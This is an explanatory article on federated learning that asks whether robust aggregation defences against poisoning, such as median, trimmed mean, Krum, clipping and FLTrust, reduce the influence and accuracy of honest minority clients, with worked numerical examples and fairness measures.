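# Do defences against poisoning in federated learning harm minority clients?

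## What are federated learning, poisoning and a minority client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server merges these changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it. Within three years, Google was using federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in the classifier behind "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).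 Researchers had also proposed it for drug discovery, fraud detection and medical imaging.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that a change came from honest training. A malicious client can therefore corrupt the shared model by sending a false change, which is called poisoning. Defences usually discount changes that lie far from the rest. Honest clients with unusual data can also send such changes, so the defences may exclude them along with the attackers.

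### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server first picks some clients; if they are phones, it picks ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each chosen client downloads the current parameters and trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that batch. The client then sends the server its update, which is the difference between its final and starting parameters. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, adds the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

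The standard rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It weights each client by how much data it holds:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ is the list of parameters at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total number held by all participating clients. McMahan and colleagues average whole models rather than updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. Some systems weight every client equally, so a clinic with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000.

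Suppose three clinics hold 600, 300 and 100 records, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For one parameter, they send updates of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.4. The parameter moves by the weighted sum, 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.04 = +0.08. If the smallest clinic is malicious and wants the parameter to move by −5, it can send −51.2. After weighting, that contributes −5.12, which combines with +0.12 from the other two clinics to give −5. The clinic could produce a move of −5,000 in the same way by sending a larger negative update.

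Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against every rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates, and for all the parameters at once. Their attacker can see the other clients' updates, which it needs to hit an exact target. A client that only wants to wreck the model can send an enormous update without seeing the others. If the attacker's weight is small, it has to send a larger update to have the same effect. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, if it knew which client was the attacker.

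An attacker who controls one client may have little effect in a system of millions of phones but do severe damage in one made up of a few organisations. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. Training lasts 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part only once, so later honest rounds can undo some of its effect. In cross-silo learning, the clients are between two and a hundred organisations, most of which take part in every round.

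The same difference affects who a minority might be. On a phone keyboard, it might be thousands of people who share a dialect, each of whose updates matters little alone. In a hospital collaboration, it might be one hospital and all its patients. These collaborations can be very small. *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) assembles seven medical datasets with natural splits by hospital, region or scanner manufacturer, and none has more than six clients.

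### Poisoning

An attacker can falsify its training data or the update it sends to the server. The common way to falsify data is label flipping. In an example from *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a hostile user relabels every apple as a banana. The client then trains normally, and its update carries the error to the server. An attacker who falsifies the update can skip the training and send any numbers it likes. This is at least as powerful, because the attacker can directly send any update that false data would produce. But it requires more control over the client's software, so Avent and colleagues think that many more clients may be able to falsify data than updates.

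An attacker can use either route to make the model worse at everything or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoored image classifier might label every green car a bird and get everything else right. Its overall accuracy would barely change, so the usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Bad updates can also come from honest clients, which may have a bug in their data-preparation code, a poor camera, or users who tap the wrong button. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or fault, and much of the work on defences assumes Byzantine clients. Defences built on that assumption are designed to work without determining why an update is strange.

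### Honest clients that differ

Clients' data differ even when every client is honest. The field calls this heterogeneity, or non-IID data (short for not "independent and identically distributed"). The differences can be large. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), which documents a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, reports that 188 of the 294 Hungarian patients were free of heart disease, compared with 8 of the 123 Swiss patients.

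For example, hospitals might train a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts each patient's risk from a few measurements. If all its parameters start at zero, the model initially gives every patient a 50% risk. One parameter sets the baseline risk. In the first training step, each hospital's update to that parameter is proportional to the fraction of its patients who are sick minus one half.

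| Hospital | Patients | With heart disease | First push on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 294 | 36.1% | −0.139 |
| Cleveland | 303 | 45.9% | −0.041 |
| Long Beach | 200 | 74.5% | +0.245 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 93.5% | +0.435 |

Weighted by number of patients, the average push is +0.053. The Swiss push is 0.38 away from that average, about twice as far as any other, even though every client is honest.

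If the Hungarian hospital flips all its labels, it reports 188 sick patients and 106 healthy ones. Its push becomes +0.139, and the average rises to +0.142. On this parameter, the attacker is now almost exactly at the average, and the honest Swiss hospital is the outlier. The model has more than a dozen parameters, and the others may well reveal the attacker, but being far from the average is clearly not the same as being dishonest.

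Clients can differ in more than their share of sick patients. Cyffers and colleagues explain that slides of tumour tissue vary between hospitals because of differences in the patients, the stain, how the slides are stored and the machine that scans them. Sometimes clients need different answers to the same input. For example, two people who type the same words on a phone may want different next words.

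### Small, minority and atypical clients

A minority client is an honest client whose data come from a group or distribution that few other clients hold. An atypical client is an honest client whose updates lie far from most others. Neither definition depends on how much data the client has, and a client can meet one without meeting the other. Having little data, having minority data and sending atypical updates often occur together, though, and writing on this subject tends to conflate them. Avent and colleagues list unequal amounts of data as a kind of non-IID data. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) lists small datasets and distinctive ones together as reasons a shared model may serve a client badly.

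Imagine some hospitals that train a model to predict heart disease from blood tests:

- A village clinic has 50 records, drawn from the same population as everyone else's. It has little data, but its patients are ordinary and, apart from the noise of a small sample, its update points the same way as the others.
- A large hospital treats a language minority that no other member sees. Heart disease is as common among these patients as elsewhere, and the blood tests predict it equally well. This is a minority client with plenty of data and unremarkable updates.
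- A third hospital has 10,000 ordinary records where most members have 500. Under FedAvg a client takes one training step per batch, so with batches of 50 this hospital takes 200 steps in one pass through its data while the others take 10. It can end up much further from the starting point. Its update is atypical because of the step count, and its patients are like everyone else's.

Small clients are not always distant ones in real data either. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, ran standard defences on three of the medical datasets from *FLamby*, with no attacker present, and recorded each client's relative influence, which is its weight in the combined update divided by the weight it would have without the defence. In the heart data, Switzerland is both the smallest client and the most distant. It was left with 30 training patients in this version, and it got between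 0.49 and 0.66 of its normal influence when the defences ignored hospital size.

In a collection of skin images from six centres, the largest client, Centre 0, holds 53.4% of the training images. A defence that takes the median of the updates cut Centre 0's influence to 0.48, while the smallest centre's rose above 1.5. In the breast cancer data, the smallest region is Canada, with 40 training patients. A defence that adopts a single client's update in each round gave Canada 4.4 times its equal share.

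If centre 0's images differ in kind from those of the other five centres, it is a minority client, even though it holds most of the images. The defences that Malkani found discounting it gave every centre an equal vote. "Minority" in this setting can therefore mean something quite different from a small or disadvantaged group of people, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### The claim, in two links

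The worry that defences harm minority clients is nearly as old as federated learning. Avent and colleagues listed it among their open problems, noting that a system may discard updates far from the median as harmful, and that federated learning can have a long tail of users whose updates look like noise. The claim is that defences treat distance from the majority as a sign of malice, so honest minority clients lose influence over the model, which then serves them worse.

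That combines two claims. The first is lost influence, which means that the defence makes an honest minority client count for less in the combined update than it otherwise would, or leads the server to reject it outright. The second is worse service, which means that the finished model makes more mistakes on the client's own data because of that lost influence. One can read lost influence off the aggregation weights, but has to test the model to detect worse service.

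A client can lose influence over the model without being harmed. If a defence rejected every update from the hospital with the language minority, the model would serve its patients just as well, because it would learn the same relation between blood tests and disease from the other hospitals' updates. Malkani's heart data show that influence and harm can be only loosely related. When hospitals were weighted equally, the median cut Switzerland's influence to 0.49, but accuracy at whichever hospital the model served worst rose from 66.6% under plain averaging to 69.8%. When hospitals were weighted by size, the median cut Switzerland's influence to zero, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%.

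Clients can also be served poorly when there is no defence. In the same experiments, switching plain averaging from equal weights to weights by size lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. And where the same input calls for different answers at different clients, one shared model will serve at least one client poorly, however the server sets the weights. A record of rejected updates is therefore evidence of harm only when accuracy figures accompany it, and low accuracy can be attributed to the defence only after comparison with a matching run without it.

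## How do the defences decide how much each client counts?

FedAvg fixes every client's weight before the updates arrive. A robust aggregation rule sets the weights afterwards by comparing the updates with one another, so a client's influence in each round depends on what the other clients sent.

Suppose six honest clients count equally and send these values for one parameter:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 4.0

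The values add up to 9.0, so their mean is 1.5. The client that sent 4.0 is atypical, and the server cannot tell whether it has unusual data or is lying. Many rules also need a number f, the operator's guess at how many clients are attackers. In the examples below, f is 1, although the true number is 0.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. Here the third and fourth values are both 1.0, so the result is 1.0. The result would be the same if the atypical client had sent 400 instead of 4.0.

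The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

TM = (x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

Here x₍₁₎ is the smallest value, x₍ₙ₎ is the largest, and n is the number of clients. With f = 1, the server drops 0.9 and 4.0 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 4 = 1.025. This excludes the client that sent 0.9, although its value is very close to most of the others. The rule always removes values from both ends, even when there is no attack and all the values are nearly identical. With f = 2, only the two middle values would remain, so the trimmed mean would equal the median.

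Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that for a well-behaved class of problems, both rules can get about as close to the right answer as any rule can when some machines are malicious. They note that resisting attackers alone is easy, since a server that always outputs zero is immune to them but useless. However, their proofs assume that every machine has the same amount of data, drawn from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues likewise assume identically distributed honest updates in their proofs about Krum, a rule described below. There are no minority clients in that setting, so an honest 4.0 is just an unlucky sample and dropping it loses little.

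When clients' data really differ, the median can discard much of what they send. Suppose three clients each have data about one thing that the others have never seen, and they send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the model learns a little from each. The median of every column is 0, so the model learns nothing. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives the same result. Something similar could happen on a phone keyboard with a word that only a few people type, because most phones would send roughly zero for any parameter that matters only to that word.

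Adding more clients does not necessarily bring the median closer to the true average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of an odd number of clients that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many clients there are. They also describe a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where the gap remains even with infinitely many samples. They call the median and several related rules "middle-seekers".

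These rules rarely exclude a client from every parameter, though. If a hospital sends the most extreme value for the baseline risk and a middling value for the effect of cholesterol, the trimmed mean drops the first value and keeps the second. A client's relative influence under these rules is therefore an average over all the parameters, and a hospital with a relative influence of 0.5 may have no influence on the parameters that matter most to its patients.

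### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum picks one client and adopts its entire update. It is the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed after showing that no fixed weighted sum is safe. The server gives each client a score:

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to client i's own, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length, taken over all the parameters at once. The client with the lowest score wins. With six clients and f = 1, each score uses the three nearest neighbours:

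| Value sent | Three nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 1.0 (three clients) | 1.0, 1.0, and 0.9 or 1.1 | 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 4.0 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 8.41 + 9 + 9 = 26.41 |

Krum returns 1.0, and breaks the three-way tie by choosing the client with the smallest identifier.

Leaving the farthest updates out of each client's score prevents two attackers from cooperating to get one of their updates chosen. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this attack works if the score adds up the squared distances to all the other clients. Suppose four honest clients send 1.0 and one attacker sends 100. The second attacker sends 20.8, which is exactly the mean of all six values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the group, so the server would choose 20.8.

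In Krum, up to f of a client's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours may be attackers, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. At least one must be honest, so n must be at least 2f + 3, or five clients for a single attacker. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that leaves the f farthest updates out of each score, where the original leaves out f + 1.

Krum gives one client all the influence in each round. In the example, that client has six times its normal share and the other five have none. If a small client's updates happen to be close to those of several other clients, it can be chosen repeatedly, as Canada was in the breast cancer data.

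Multi-Krum averages several clients, so it discards less than Krum. Malkani's version scores every client once and averages the n − f clients with the lowest scores. In this example, those are the five clients other than the atypical one, and their average is 5.0 / 5 = 1.0. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues proved safe, the server runs Krum, sets aside the client it selects, and repeats until it has m clients to average. That requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with six clients and f = 1 it could select only one. They left open whether the quicker single-pass version has the same guarantee.

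Both rules accept or reject a client's update as a whole. If a hospital's update differs enough from the others in one parameter, either rule can reject all of it, even if every other parameter matches.

Large models have the opposite problem. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest clients typically differ by 0.01 on each. The distance between two of them is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 10. An attacker who adds 5 to a single parameter raises its distance only to √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2, even though 5 is 500 times the normal difference on that parameter. An honest client with one very unusual parameter would be just as hard to detect by distance.

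*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) warns that attackers can exploit the high dimension of modern models and proposes a rule called Bulyan. Bulyan first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f clients. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest their median. It needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so it cannot run on the six-client example even with f = 1. If a seventh client sends 1.0, the rule can select five clients, and the one that sent 4.0 has by far the worst score. The three values nearest the median of the selected five are all 1.0, so the result is 1.0. Even if Krum selects an atypical client, the second step can still drop its values for individual parameters.

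### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

minimise over z: Σₖ αₖ ‖z − Δₖ‖

The αₖ are the clients' weights, all equal for now. The ordinary mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so clients farther away pull harder on the result. Without the square, every client pulls equally hard at any distance.

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0. With more parameters, it can differ a great deal from the coordinate-wise median. For the three clients that sent (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean, because the three updates are equally far from one another. The coordinate-wise median of the same updates was (0, 0, 0). So whether a client with rare data loses its contribution can depend on which median the server uses.

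Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, brought this rule to federated learning under the name RFA. Since no simple formula gives the answer, the server approaches it in steps. It starts with a guess, weights each client by one divided by its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.)

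The first guess is the mean, 1.5. The atypical client is 2.5 away from it and the others are between 0.4 and 0.6 away, so the first step gives the atypical client 3.8% of the weight instead of an equal share of 16.7%, and the new guess is 1.12. Two more steps bring it to about 1.045. Pillutla and colleagues stop after three steps in their experiments, so the atypical client may keep a small influence that the exact median would have removed.

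In RFA, each device computes its own weight, and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the totals. A minority client could therefore lose most of its influence without the server's operator being able to tell which client it was. The protocol requires devices to compute their weights honestly, so Pillutla and colleagues assume that attackers don't cheat at that step.

### Clipping

Clipping keeps every client in the average and shortens the updates that are too long. In centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's combined update. It measures how far each client's update is from v and cuts any distance greater than a radius τ down to τ:

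v_new = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the six differences are −0.1, 0, 0, 0, +0.1 and +3.0. The server cuts the last one to +0.5. The differences now average 0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.083, and the server adds this to v to get 1.083.

The atypical client still moves the model in its own direction, but only a sixth as far as it would in a plain average. If the server repeats the step on the same updates, the result settles at 1.1, where the atypical client's pull of 0.5 balances the combined pull of the others. Karimireddy and colleagues found that one step is often enough.

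The result depends heavily on the radius, τ. With τ = 3, clipping shortens none of the updates in the example, and the result is the plain mean, 1.5. With τ close to zero, the model hardly moves. Malkani starts from the median distance between honest updates and the previous combined update, rounds it to a preset grid, and checks the choice on held-out data. Before rounding, this radius shortens about half of all honest updates. However, centred clipping barely shortens an update that is slightly beyond the radius, so it is gentler than the trimmed mean on clients near the edge of the group.

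Norm clipping is simpler and measures length from zero. The server shortens any update longer than a cap C, averages the results and usually adds random noise:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ · min(1, C / ‖Δᵢ‖) + noise

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) lists caps on the size of updates among the popular defences against backdoors. A cap stops an attacker from outweighing the other clients by sending a very large update. With a cap of 0.5, the malicious clinic that sent −51.2 in the earlier three-clinic example could contribute only 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05, and the parameter would rise by 0.07.

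In the six-client example, a cap of 2 cuts 4.0 to 2.0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average before noise is 7.0 / 6 = 1.167. The cap does not affect an atypical client whose update is short. A client that sent −1.0 would differ from all the others and still keep its full weight. A client with ordinary data but many training steps, however, may send a long update and lose influence.

The noise makes the method resemble differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result barely depends on any one participant. Researchers call it "weak differential privacy" when the noise is too small to give a useful guarantee and mainly serves to weaken a backdoor. Every parameter gets the same amount of noise, but a pattern that only one client teaches is easier to drown out. With a thousand clients and a cap of 2, one client can move the average by at most 0.002.

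### Similarity and trust

FoolsGold and FLTrust compare the directions of updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions.

FoolsGold is a defence against one attacker who controls many fake clients. Such clients all push towards the same goal, so the rule treats close similarity as suspicious. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far into a running total Hᵢ, and the client's weight starts at

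1 − maxⱼ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

where j runs over the other clients. Further steps protect honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker and push the weights towards 0 or 1.

Giving less weight to clients that resemble each other favours unusual clients, which reverses the usual worry about minority clients. If five mainstream clients have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, each starts with a weight of 0.1. A sixth client whose highest similarity to any other client is 0.2 starts with a weight of 0.8. The three clients that each had something unique to contribute would all keep full weight. But two hospitals that serve the same minority could look like two copies of one attacker. Lachnit and Karame found that FoolsGold and Bulyan are more effective than the literature usually reports when honest clients train with well-chosen settings.

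FLTrust needs a small, clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it to get its own update Δ₀ and gives each client a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

It then rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. In the six-client example, all the updates are positive, so they point the same way and get a trust score of 1. If the server's update is 1.0, each client's update becomes 1.0, and so does the average. Rescaling shortens the atypical client's update, but that client still gets the same weight as the others.

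With two parameters, the score depends on how closely a client's update matches the direction of the server's. If the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (1, 1) scores 0.71 and one that sends (0, 1) scores 0. Being in the majority doesn't raise a client's score. If five clients out of six sent (0, 1), all five would score 0. The server computes its update from examples that the operator collected, so a minority client can score well if those examples include people like its own, and a majority client can score badly if its people are missing from them.

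### When the atypical client has company

Now suppose that one of the mainstream clients has data like the outlier's, and the six values are

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 4.0, 4.1

The trimmed mean now drops 0.9 and 4.1 and gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 4.0) / 4 = 1.775, up from 1.025. The client that sent 4.0 went from no influence to more than an equal share because another client sent a slightly more extreme value. The median barely moves, to (1.0 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.05.

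| Rule | One outlier | Two outliers | What it does to a lone outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.017 | Counts it fully |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.05 | Ignores its size, parameter by parameter |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 1.025 | 1.775 | Drops its extreme values |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Rejects its whole update |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1, keeping five | 1.0 | 1.6 | Rejects its whole update |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 | Limits its pull to that of any other client |
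| Centred clipping, from 1.0, τ = 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.167 | Shortens its distance from the centre |
| Norm clipping, C = 2, before noise | 1.167 | 1.333 | Shortens its update |

Multi-Krum behaves much like the trimmed mean here. It has to keep five clients, so it keeps the one at 4.0 and rejects the one at 4.1, which has nearly the same data but is 0.1 further out. The average becomes 8.0 / 5 = 1.6.

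If k clients send the most extreme values at one end, the trimmed mean drops f of those values and keeps k − f, so any group larger than f has some influence on the average. Krum requires a much larger group. It scores each client by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so in a tight group far from everyone else, each client's score includes some distant clients unless the group has at least n − f − 1 members. With 20 clients and f = 4, the group needs 15 members. Krum can still select a client from a smaller group if the other clients are scattered enough.

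The number of neighbours used can matter in such cases. The Krum variant in *Fixing by Mixing* uses four here rather than three, so even the mainstream clients' scores include the distance to one outlier. The client at 1.1 is the mainstream client nearest to the outliers, and it wins with the lowest score, 8.47, compared with 9.02 for those at 1.0.

The rules differ in kind as well as in strictness. Krum, Multi-Krum and the first stage of Bulyan choose whole clients, the median and trimmed mean discard individual values, and clipping only shortens large updates. False exclusion means rejecting an honest client's update, so only rules that reject updates can cause it. An operator who uses clipping will therefore record no false exclusions, even if a minority client loses five-sixths of its influence in every round.

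### How many clients each rule needs

The guarantees hold only if there are enough clients for the assumed number of attackers:

| Rule | Condition | Fewest clients for f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Krum, single-pass Multi-Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 5 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 7 |
| Centred clipping | attackers at most 10% of clients, in the original proof | 10 |

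Many medical collaborations don't meet these conditions. The *FLamby* collaborations are all too small for Bulyan, even with a single attacker. With four hospitals, Krum can't be used either, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is the same as the median. The 10% limit for centred clipping is less of an obstacle, because Karimireddy and colleagues didn't try to find the best possible limit and expect that a more careful analysis could raise it. They also tested the rule with 5 attackers among 25 clients (20%) and found that it usually did best. However, their proof doesn't cover one attacker among six hospitals, which is 17%.

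If the server samples a new set of devices each round, n is the number of devices in that round, and a sample may by chance contain too many attackers. Pillutla and colleagues calculate how large the sample must be for their geometric median. If a quarter of all devices are corrupt, the server must sample about 700 per round to be 99% sure that the guarantee will hold through 3.3 million rounds. Their proof also assumes that all devices have the same data distribution.

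The defender has to choose f, the assumed number of malicious clients, without knowing the true number. Setting f too low lets attackers through, while setting it too high makes the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum discard more honest clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) examines this problem.

The median and geometric median do not use f, and clipping uses a radius or cap instead. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each client is honest and uses it as the client's weight. The estimate depends on how far the client's model is from the weighted average, relative to how spread out the models are. The server recomputes the average, the spread and the probabilities in turn until they settle. This removes the need to guess f, but an honest client far from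 the rest will still get a low probability of being honest, because the estimate is based on distance.

### Where data size comes in

All the examples so far give the six clients equal weight. FedAvg instead weights clients by how much data they have, and a server can combine such weights with a robust rule in two ways. It can use them inside the robust step, so that a large client counts as many votes, or it can count clients equally when filtering and apply the weights only to the updates that remain.

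The choice matters most when one client is very large. If the client that sent 4.0 in the first six values holds 55% of the data and each of the others holds 9%, the weighted mean is 0.55 × 4.0 + 0.09 × 5.0 = 2.65, where 5.0 is the sum of the other five values. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of weights passes one half. The other five clients' weights add up to only 45%, so the weighted median is 4.0. The weighted geometric median is also 4.0. The large client alone decides both medians, whatever the other five send.

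If the server filters first, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 4.0 as before, which excludes the client with most of the data from the average for this parameter. The four remaining clients hold equal amounts of data, so the result is 1.025. Weighted centred clipping gives a result in between, 1.275. It clips the large client's deviation to 0.5 and multiplies it by the client's 0.55 share of the data, for a contribution of 0.275.

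Weighting by data size further reduces a small atypical client's influence when the defence has already shortened its update. If the client that sent 4.0 holds 5% of the data, its pull under centred clipping is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, compared with 0.083 under equal weights. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum drop its 4.0 with or without weighting. Krum returns a single update rather than an average, so data size doesn't affect its result.

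Putting the weights inside the robust step also changes how many clients an attacker needs. RFA does this, and its protection holds as long as corrupt clients have less than half of the total weight, so a single corrupt hospital with 55% of the data can break it. Malkani saw one centre take control of the weighted medians in the skin-image data, and recommends filtering by client count first and applying weights afterwards. A malicious client may also lie about how much data it has. Malkani assumes that hospitals report their true sizes, but notes that inflated sizes would make the weighted rules fail sooner.

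Papers sometimes use the same name for rules that weight clients differently. Pillutla and colleagues weight RFA by data size, while *FedSECA* (2024) lists RFA among its comparison methods and gives each of K clients a weight of 1/K. In a group of ten, a clinic with 1% of the data would start with 1% of the total weight in the first version and 10% in the second, before either version reduced its weight for being unusual.

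## How is fairness between clients measured?

Rejection rates and relative influence test the claim that honest minority clients lose influence. Accuracy on each client's own data tests the claim that the model then serves them worse. Demographic measures also test for worse service, but they compare groups of people, whichever clients hold their data. (Shapley values and similar measures are about something else, namely how much credit each client deserves for the finished model.)

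### Rejection and influence

For defences that reject whole updates, the basic measure is the false-exclusion rate, worked out separately for minority and majority clients:

FER(g) = honest updates from group g that the server rejects / all honest updates from group g

One way to measure fairness is to compare the share of honest updates that the server rejects from minority clients with the share it rejects from majority clients, for example 30% against 5%. Both rates are needed to tell whether a defence treats the groups differently. Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*, trained a model to predict whether athletes are tall, with 29 honest clients holding records of South Asian athletes and 60 holding records of others. Over 100 rounds, a distance-based defence rejected 385 of the 2,900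 updates from the South Asian clients, or 13%. There is no matching count for the majority clients, so this figure doesn't show that the defence rejected minority updates at a higher rate.

A server that accepts everything has a false-exclusion rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside the share of attackers caught. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both. It looks at the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss, which come from the clients that the current model fits worst, rather than using group labels. One defence tested, BOBA, rejected at most 5.6% of these updates on any of four datasets, but it caught only 14% to 37% of the malicious updates.

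Krum rejects all but one client in every round, so counting how often it selects each client is more useful than counting how often it rejects them. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) counted selections for honest clients holding rare images.

Relative influence is a client's share of the combined update divided by the share it would have without the defence. It also covers rules that shorten updates or use only parts of them. A value of 1 means the defence doesn't change the client's share, and 0 means the client contributes nothing to the combined update.

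The highest possible value is 1 divided by the client's normal share. The six regions in the breast cancer data have equal shares, so the maximum is 6, and Canada's 4.4 under Krum means that Krum chose Canada in about 73% of rounds. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the images in the skin-image data, so its maximum under weighting by size is 1 / 0.534 = 1.87. Malkani found that it reached this maximum under the weighted median, which means that it had total control even though its value was much lower than Canada's.

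### Accuracy at each client

Suppose a model trained without a defence is right on 90%, 88%, 86% and 60% of the test examples at four clients. With a defence, the figures are 93%, 92%, 91% and 52%. Writing aₖ for the accuracy at client k, ā for the mean and K for the number of clients, the usual summaries are:

| Measure | Formula | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ā = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ | 81 | 82 |
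| Variance | (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² | 149 | 300.5 |
| Worst-client accuracy | min aₖ | 60 | 52 |
| Accuracy-parity ratio | min aₖ / max aₖ | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The mean improves although the fourth client loses 8 points. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a model that performs well on average may still harm specific clients. Weighting the mean by each client's number of test examples hides the loss even more. If the fourth client holds 4% of the test examples and the others hold 32% each, the weighted mean rises from 86.9 to 90.4.

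Wang and colleagues introduced the accuracy-parity ratio, which is 1 when the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 when it gets everything wrong for one of them. In larger systems, the lowest accuracy for any single client may be due to chance, so Sun and colleagues instead report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients.

Variance and the parity ratio measure inequality rather than harm. If accuracy fell to 60% at all four clients, the variance would be 0 and the ratio 1, even though no client's accuracy had improved. If the four accuracies rose to 99%, 97%, 95% and 61%, the ratio would fall to 0.62, even though every client was better off.

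Worst-client accuracy detects harm to whichever client is served worst, but it doesn't follow any particular client. In Malkani's heart data, the worst-served hospital under plain averaging was Hungary when hospitals were weighted equally and Long Beach when they were weighted by size. It was never Switzerland, the smallest and most atypical hospital. Worst-client accuracy can therefore rise while a minority client's accuracy falls, so a study of minority clients has to report their accuracy separately.

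### Losing influence and being served better

A client can get a better model when its own update has no influence. Suppose three large hospitals send 1.0 for some parameter and a small one sends 4.0, because its 30 training patients happen to be unusual even for that hospital. The value that would work best for the small hospital's future patients is 1.2. The mean of the four updates is 1.75, which is 0.55 too high. The median is 1.0, which is only 0.2 too low, and it would be 1.0 whatever the small hospital sent.

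If 4.0 really were the best value for the hospital's future patients, the same loss of influence would hurt them. The updates are identical in the two cases, so any measure of influence gives the same result for both. Distinguishing them requires measuring accuracy on patients the hospital did not train on.

### Outcomes for people

Equal accuracy across clients can hide large differences between people. Suppose every hospital has 90 majority patients, for whom the model is 95% accurate, and 10 minority patients, for whom it is 50% accurate. Accuracy is then 90.5% at every hospital, so the parity ratio is a perfect 1 even though the gap between the two groups of patients is 45 percentage points.

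*Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning* (2021) treats fairness between clients and fairness between groups with different sensitive attributes as separate goals. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) proves that optimising the model for the worst-off client and optimising it for the worst-off group are equivalent only under certain conditions.

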